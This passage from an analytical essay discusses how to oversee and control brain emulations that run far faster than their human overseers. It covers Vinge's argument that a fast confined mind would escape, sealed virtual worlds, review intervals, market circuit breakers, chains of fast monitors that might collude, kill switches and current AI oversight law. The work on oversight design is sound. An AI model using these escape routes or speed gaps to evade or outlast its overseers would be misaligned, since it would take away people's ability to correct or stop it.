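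Instead of arguing with the copy, a company could change what it wants. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes how this might go with an invented emulation called Emma. Emma is a composite of thousands of volunteers' brains, so nobody can predict her values from one person's record. Her makers tempt her with fake chances to escape, copy herself or kill her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, they erase her memory and adjust her brain. They make her anxious or afraid each time she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. They stage betrayals and bereavements to test whether her new loyalties hold. Finally, they give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values.

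One stage of this lasts ten million subjective years and takes just under two calendar years. A single copy would have to run more than five million times faster than a person to fit that in, so the makers presumably run many at once. They then sell her to the public, with special editions for armies and dictatorships.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this would wrong Emma if she has moral standing, including brainwashing her and making her suffer, and they conclude that developers should hold off until they can avoid such wrongs. Her case also shows a flaw in premise 6. By the end, Emma's values are deep and feel authentic to her. If she took over the world, she would decide what happened by acting on her own wishes, which her makers had instilled in her.

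Making the copy this loyal might make it a worse engineer for the pump company. Hanson suggests in *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and culture have already adapted human minds to loyal teamwork, so pushing them further may reduce other abilities, such as mental agility. An engineer who can't reflect on what pumps are for may design poor ones. The company's wishes can also change. Its managers and shareholders disagree, and both read the copy's reports, which may influence what they want.

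### When competition decides

The pump company may have less choice than it seems. Suppose a competitor finds an edit that makes its copies care only about work, and its workforce then grows 5 per cent more each month than the pump company's. After eight years, it will have grown about a hundred times as much. The pump company will have to make the same edit or go out of business, even if its managers object to the edit.

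Shulman expects this sort of pressure wherever emulations compete without limits. Firms would have to adopt changes that raised output, even ones that risked insanity or altered values, and the population might become one that earlier people and emulations would have thought worthless. According to Wiley, the investor Jaan Tallinn worried at the 2019 workshop about an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that are not quite human, and asked what would happen if giving up part of their humanity brought some other advantage.

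Hanson's low-wage economy of short-lived copies is a milder version. Most of its emulations are near their most productive subjective age, 50 or more. They are recognisably people, and many may be content. But nobody chose that world. The engineer wanted village pumps and the company wanted profits, which competition would drive down along with wages. Shulman thinks emulations would try to form a single authority strong enough to end this competition, if they could do so before it had changed them too much.

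Salamon and Shulman argue that even a peaceful world of emulations is "not a stable state". If human researchers can build general AI, emulated researchers can build it sooner, so the period of emulations ends either in AI or in a lasting halt to research. They still think emulation would probably improve the odds of safe AI. In Salamon's example, a country with a four-year lead over its rivals runs emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, which gives them 4,000 subjective years to make AI safe.

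But the researchers would have to keep caring about safety for 4,000 subjective years. If they work straight through, their values could drift. Restarting them from an early state would prevent that, but they would lose what they had learned since. And if general AI arrives before emulation, as most forecasters expect, their research will come too late.

### A copy that declines to rule

The engineer's copy might be able to take over but not want to. Vinge describes an appealing version of this, a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed could do a day's engineering in 29 seconds and have the rest of the day to itself, though the pump company would surely give it more work.

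One reason to decline is the mathematician I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge liked the rule but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe it, because the payoff is so hard to state. The copy has a practical motive to follow it. Chips improve, so the fastest mind in the world this year may be slow in ten years, and a faster mind would then have power over it. But that faster mind would gain nothing by rewarding the copy's good behaviour.

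The copy must also keep refusing power for as long as it runs, whereas Washington had to turn it down only a few times in his life. If the copy has a 1 per cent chance of changing its mind in each subjective year, the chance that it is still refusing after a century is 37 per cent, and at 10,000 times human speed a century takes less than four days. For it to have the same chance of refusing for a whole calendar year, the risk in each subjective year would have to be a hundred times lower. Real people are probably steadier than this, since someone who has refused for fifty years has usually made a habit of it.

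If the copy holds out, someone else could still gain the same power, because the company still owns the computers and can scan another volunteer, and its competitors can do the same. A copy that cares about the world might then feel obliged to step in, if only to keep someone worse from taking over. The hope in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* is that an emulation would do something very like this and stop unsafe AI before it killed everyone. To be sure that nobody else ruled, the copy would have to prevent every company and government from running a faster mind, which it could hardly do without ruling them.

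## Control when the overseer is slower

A company that can't be sure what its engineer's copy will want after a few subjective centuries can still try to supervise it. The *overseer* is whoever is responsible for watching, correcting or stopping an emulation. This job is hard because, at 10,000 times human speed, the copy could live through most of a career between one daily meeting and the next. The copy's intelligence is a more familiar problem, since it is no cleverer than the original engineer and many managers already supervise people cleverer than themselves.

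*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to step in and some means of changing the outcome. A gap in speed leaves the overseer's formal authority intact, but it takes away the time for review and produces too much evidence to use, because nobody can read 27 years of notes in a day. Even with a stop button, the overseer may act too late to prevent the damage.

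### Vinge's prisoner

The engineer Eric Drexler thought people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. Vinge disagreed and asked readers to imagine being locked in at home, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, five minutes for the masters would be nine and a half years for the prisoner. Vinge argued that the prisoner would find a way to escape within some years of the prisoner's own time.

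The argument needs five premises, of which Vinge spells out little more than the first.

1. The prisoner thinks about a million times faster than its keepers and runs without a break.
2. It wants to get out.
3. It stays sane and able to plan for years.
4. Its confinement has a weakness that it can find by thinking about what it already knows and what comes through the link.
5. The keepers don't notice the plan, or change the arrangements, in time.

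Speed makes premise 5 very likely, because little time may have passed for the keepers. It doesn't make premise 2 more likely, and it makes premise 3 less likely, as Vinge partly admits when he says he expects such a mind to burn out.

Premise 4 depends on information as well as time. If the confinement has no weakness, more time to think won't help the prisoner escape. If finding a weakness requires a fact from outside, the prisoner has to wait for the keepers to supply it, and at a million times human speed, a five-minute wait lasts almost a decade. Still, people rarely build anything complicated without mistakes. Widely used programs have contained serious flaws for more than 20 years before anyone noticed, and a prisoner at that speed would experience 20 years in ten and a half minutes. Vinge's conclusion therefore seems plausible for a prisoner that runs continuously at a million times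 human speed. At five times human speed, 20 subjective years take four calendar years, which gives the keepers plenty of time to find the flaw first.

### A sealed virtual world

A 2010 philosophy paper on superintelligence describes a stricter form of confinement. Programmers would build the first AIs inside a simulated world with its own laws of physics, designed so that nothing inside could affect anything outside. They could then watch the AIs before deciding whether to allow them any contact with people.

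The paper concludes that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that affected nobody would be useless, and even watching it lets information out. The programmers can also open the seal whenever they choose, so its strength depends on what an AI could learn about them and say to them. A strict seal would therefore also stop information from getting in. Nobody would talk to the AIs, and the AIs would have no human books and as few clues as possible that someone had designed their world.

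A copied engineer already has a lifetime of knowledge about people, remembers fifteen years of working for its host, and probably knows that it is a copy. It also needs the specifications for the pump, and somebody has to read its design. So the host can't keep the copy ignorant in the way the paper recommends, though the host can still limit what the copy learns from now on.

The paper still recommends virtual worlds for early AIs, because even imperfect containment should give people time to observe them. That seems right for an emulation of ordinary intelligence too, as long as the period is long enough for the human observers, who think more slowly than the copy.

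### The cybernetic gap

Sandberg uses the term *cybernetic gap* for the loss of control that occurs when a process runs much faster than whoever is steering it. Cybernetics is the study of control by feedback, in which a controller measures something, compares it with a target and makes a correction. A thermostat that measured the temperature only at noon could not keep a house from freezing every night, even if its thermometer were perfect.

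A rule in engineering is that a controller needs more than two measurements per cycle to follow a repeating change. With fewer, the measurements can show a pattern that isn't there, which is why wagon wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards. If a copy is cheerful every subjective morning and desperate every night, but the overseer's checks always fall in the morning, the reports will describe the copy as content.

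The table shows what a review once every 24 hours means at different speeds. The last column assumes that a person needs an hour to check one subjective day of the copy's work and that each reviewer works eight hours a day.

| Speedup factor | Subjective time between daily reviews | Calendar time for one subjective day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 days | 4.8 hours | 1 |
| 100 | 100 days | 14 minutes | 13 |
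| 10,000 | 27 years | 8.6 seconds | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 0.09 seconds | 125,000 |

At five times human speed, a daily review is closer supervision than many employees get. At 10,000 times, the copy lives about 27 years in a day. The company could in theory hire 1,250 reviewers, but each would see a different week or so of the copy's life, and someone would still have to notice if its attitude changed between year 3 and year 19. At a million times, the copy lives about 2,700 years in a day, and by the end of it might not be worth reviewing. Vinge thought a mind that never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person after a few thousand years.

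These figures also assume that the overseer acts as soon as something goes wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's automated monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began looking at it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. The first response was quick by human standards, but a copy running at 10,000 times human speed would have had the equivalent of 104 days before the alarm, another three weeks before anyone looked and almost three more years before the run stopped.

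### Slower, or in shorter bursts

The simplest remedy is to cap the speedup factor. With a cap of 100, an hourly check would cover about four subjective days. This cap would barely delay the pump project, because at that speed most of the time already goes on waiting for parts and tests. But a mathematician's copy needs only to think, so the same cap would reduce its speed by 99 per cent.

A host could instead let the copy run at full speed for a while, pause it, review what it did and start it again. Let *T* be the subjective time the copy runs between reviews, *r* the calendar time each review takes, and *s* the speedup factor. The copy's average speed is then

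*T* / (*T*/*s* + *r*).

If the company pauses a copy for an hour-long review after every subjective day, a copy with a speedup factor of 10,000 averages just under 24 times human speed. Amdahl's law applies here too. Faster chips barely help, because the machine spends nearly all its time waiting for the reviewer.

Longer runs between reviews raise the copy's average speed. If reviewers work around the clock and spend an hour on each review, a copy reviewed after every 46 subjective days averages 1,000 times human speed. This is little supervision for the work being done, though some doctoral students get less. A host that accepts it can keep a very large lead and still check the copy about 22 times a day.

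The reviewers are likely to tire first. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure, and these reviewers would know that a very expensive machine was idle while they read. Pausing gives them time to think, but in an hour they could read only part of 46 days of work.

### Free to think, slow to act

A host could also leave the copy running and restrict what it can do in the outside world. The copy might do 27 years of thinking in a day, but its designs, messages and payments would wait until a person released them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly recommends limited permissions for routine actions and separate authorisation for the most important ones.

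Such limits suit the pump company quite well, because its factory can't use more than a few designs a year and it loses little by releasing them slowly. They suit a trading firm badly, since a trade that waits an hour for approval may be worthless. Selective waiting would reduce these losses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests holding up only the steps that depend on an unapproved action while everything else continues, then rechecking those steps before they go ahead.

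This arrangement is weak because the overseer sees only finished products. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch AI agents' errors by checking outputs and need to supervise the agents as they work. A copy that had spent five subjective years on a design would understand it much better than a reviewer who had an afternoon to check it, whether or not the copy was honest. Tests help when faults show up quickly, as when a pump leaks, but they help less with advice to a minister, which may take years to turn out badly.

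Restricting actions also does nothing about value drift, so a host would do better to pause the copy while it waits for an answer.

### Halts in financial markets

Markets have already tried letting fast machines run until some measurement passes a set limit, then stopping them automatically. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two American regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traced the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

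The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies' shares. One fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 pm, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* reports that the index fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2.51.

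CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel their orders. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but an official advisory committee agreed. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee thought five seconds had worked that day but might be too short if big news moved the market.

The pause covered only the E-Mini, though. At about the same time, buyers were disappearing from the market for individual shares, and some of those shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, which they could do because they kept the records. A company that has built a factory around a fast copy's design can't undo that so easily.

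Regulators responded by halting trading in any large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. Later halts had mixed results. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, but dropped it after it closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, apparently because traders rushed to sell before the limit was reached. American exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, and concluded afterwards that the halts had worked as intended.

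*Speed bumps* are much shorter delays that apply all the time. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second, which gives its computers time to update certain prices before a faster trader can exploit the old ones. No human can react in that time, so a speed bump helps only if another machine is already monitoring the market. Its design matters too. Haoming Chen and colleagues found in 2017 that a Canadian exchange's speed bump, which some traders could avoid, raised costs elsewhere in the market.

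### Too fast to see

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, studied millisecond-scale trading data and found large numbers of extreme price movements that lasted less than a second. They concluded that markets behave differently at such speeds because humans can no longer intervene and only machines take part.

A data firm first described "mini flash crashes" in single shares as unbroken price movements of at least 0.8 per cent within a second and a half. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* puts their number at 18,520 between 2006 and 2011. About a dozen a day were still occurring some years later.

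Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, doubt that machines reacting to one another cause most mini flash crashes. In at least 60 per cent of the events they studied, most of the price change came from a single order. That weakens the idea of a new machine ecology, since one oversized order is an old kind of mistake, and a limit on order size could prevent many such mistakes. A human overseer is too slow whatever the cause. Prices fully recovered within the next 100 trades in fewer than 40 per cent of cases.

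Even afterwards, people may struggle to work out what happened. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* cites the official review of a sudden price swing in American government bonds in October 2014. The reviewers examined individual participants' trading records and still found no single clear cause. A host that lets its copy run and reads the logs later would probably have some of the same difficulty.

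Automatic halts are also unusually easy to set up in markets, because a price is a single number that everybody agrees on. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that somebody has to specify a kill switch's trigger in advance, which is hard when an AI agent works in unfamiliar situations. The pump company could halt its copy if the copy spent too much money or sent too many messages, but it has no way to measure whether the copy has stopped caring about villagers.

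Gardhouse and colleagues add that rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state, and that some actions can't be undone. The company can restore last week's copy of the mind, but it can't undo everything the mind has done since.

### Overseers that run as fast

If people are too slow to oversee the engineer's copy, the host could run a second emulation beside it at the same speed, with a button that pauses them both. The second copy should come from a different person, who is less likely to have the same blind spots. Running it would double the hardware bill, and the host would then have to decide who watches the second copy.

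One answer is a chain of overseers, in which a person supervises an emulation running at 100 times human speed, and that emulation supervises the engineer's copy running at 10,000 times. If hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, the middle overseer costs a hundredth as much as the engineer's copy. But each overseer is still 100 times slower than the mind it supervises. For each day of its own life, the middle overseer must summarize 100 days of the copy's, and each day the person must read a summary of 100 days of those summaries.

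AI companies already work in a similar way. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's reports that AI agents on the company's most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of them. AI then filters and summarises these, and people read about 50. Anthropic says it did not test the summarising and human review steps extensively. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to check, checking them at the usual rate would take almost two years, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

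Fast monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or collude with them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws and counting how many get past both machines and people. American airport security does this with images of imaginary weapons. Developers and outside testers have tested AI monitors this way, but nobody has published a similar test of the human overseers behind them. The pump company could do the same by planting faults in the copy's designs, though this would waste some subjective months.

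An overseer also needs much less freedom than an engineer. If it can only pause the engineer and call a person, its mistakes waste time and electricity. It also doesn't have to learn for decades, so the host could replace it every subjective week with a new copy from the same saved state, before it drifted or made friends with the engineer. This makes fast overseers much more promising than fast rulers. But at 10,000 times human speed, weekly replacement means creating and ending about 1,400 copies a day, which is a separate moral problem.

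### Who sets the clock

The pump company is in a stronger position than the masters in Vinge's story, who are simply slow, because its copy runs at 10,000 times human speed only while the company lets it. The company can slow the copy down, stop it in the middle of a thought, or leave it off for a month while lawyers argue, and the copy can't use that month to prepare. This control would defeat most plans that depend on having years to think.

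The advantage helps only if the host is willing to use it. Vinge doubted that anyone would for long, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted version, putting its owner at a competitive disadvantage. The strength of this pressure depends on the job. Suppose one pump company pauses its copy for an hour's review after each subjective day, and a rival never pauses. On the two-year pump project, which is 90 per cent thinking, the careful company finishes in about 100 days and the rival in 73. The careful company might well accept that four-week delay. On work that is all thinking, the rival gets more than 400 times as much done in the same period.

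Pistillo and colleagues see the same pressure at AI companies, where each step that a machine takes over makes the remaining human steps look slower. Anthropic reported that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person, so removing the person would make the sessions about five times as fast if nothing else changed.

Dependence on the copy weakens the host's position more gradually. Once the company relies on the copy's earnings, its managers will want very good evidence before they shut it down, and a fast copy leaves them little time to gather that evidence. A company that wants to remain able to shut the copy down should practise, for example by running without it for a week every year.

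When many hosts run copies, no one controls the speed of all of them. If ten companies run fast engineers and one company sees something alarming, it can pause only its own engineers. The five-second halt in 2010 was similarly limited because it did not stop trading in individual shares. Rival hosts could agree on a common speed cap or halt, but each would want to check that the others had complied, and the agreement would not bind a thief who had stolen a copy's file.

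### Restraining a person

The copy is a hazard to manage, but it may also be a person who has done nothing wrong. If it feels nothing, restraining it wrongs nobody, but the company has no way to find out whether it feels anything. A copy that remembers a childhood and asks to be let out has a stronger claim than most machines to be treated as though it can feel.

Slowing the copy to human speed is the easiest restraint to defend, because everyone else lives at that speed and the copy loses none of its own experience. Running the copy at a tenth of human speed is much harder to justify, since its children would age ten years for every year it experienced.

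A paused copy wouldn't notice the pause or suffer during it, and it would resume with all its plans intact. But in the meantime a parent might have died, or the company might have settled an argument without it. A pause with no end date would be hard to distinguish from death. The philosophy paper on sealed worlds suggests that switching off a world of conscious AIs could be a form of genocide, but finds nothing to prevent people from slowing the simulation's clock.

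Speed can make confinement cruel. Police in England and Wales can usually hold a suspect for 24 hours before they must charge or release them. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would experience that as 27 years. Any law that protected emulations would have to set such limits in subjective time, or require the host to slow a confined copy down. Vinge warned about confining a fast mind, so reducing the subjective time it spends confined would be safer as well as kinder.

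Quarantine is probably the closest precedent. Governments sometimes confine people who may carry a dangerous infection, even though they have done nothing wrong and may turn out to be healthy. Most people accept this if the danger is real, the restriction is no harsher than necessary, and somebody independent can end it. A short period of pauses and checks after the scan could meet those conditions, but not if the company extended it for centuries of the copy's own time because the copy designs profitable pumps. The company earns money from the copy's captivity, so a court or guardian should decide whether the restrictions are still justified.

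Monitoring could also invade the copy's privacy. An overseer who can inspect every simulated synapse may one day be able to read the copy's thoughts, which no employer can do to its staff. Automated monitors that look only for specified dangers would intrude less than a manager browsing through the copy's memories.

### What the rules of 2025 and 2026 require

No law yet deals with copied people, but several require human oversight of AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

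The rule doesn't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July moved the deadline for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI built into other products is 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum speed for a system, no maximum interval between reviews, and no time limit for pressing the stop button. It covers speed only implicitly, by requiring that people can oversee the system "effectively". Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the article relies on people being able to follow a system's behaviour as it happens and to stop or reverse it, both of which are hard with AI agents that work at superhuman speed. The company that makes a system must design it for oversight, while the company that uses it must appoint competent overseers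 but has no clear duty to carry out the measures the maker recommends.

The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough that an emulation might fit it. Whether the emulation counted as high-risk would depend mostly on its job. Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to an engineer's copy that designed pumps, but it would apply if the same copy sorted job applications.

Naming an overseer can also make matters worse. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented. An employee who has a stop button and oversees a copy that lives a week every minute would be a good example.

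The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers loss of control and a model's ability to evade human oversight. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code offers little concrete guidance on what to do about them and doesn't discuss emergency stops.

American rules focus on disclosure. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law normally allows 15 days for a report, during which a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience 411 years. Two bills before Congress in November 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give federal officials emergency powers over dangerous AI. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that officials could use such powers well without knowing how much work AI agents have taken over inside AI companies.

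Companies' own practices come closer to dealing with speed, because some include response times. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff almost always review flagged transcripts within a week, and that staff who receive certain urgent alerts must dismiss them or pause the activity within 30 minutes. They propose that developers report how long it takes to get from an agent's action to the alarm, from the alarm to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. No law required this in November 2026. They also measure these delays in calendar time, as everyone now does, and 30 minutes is about seven months to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed.
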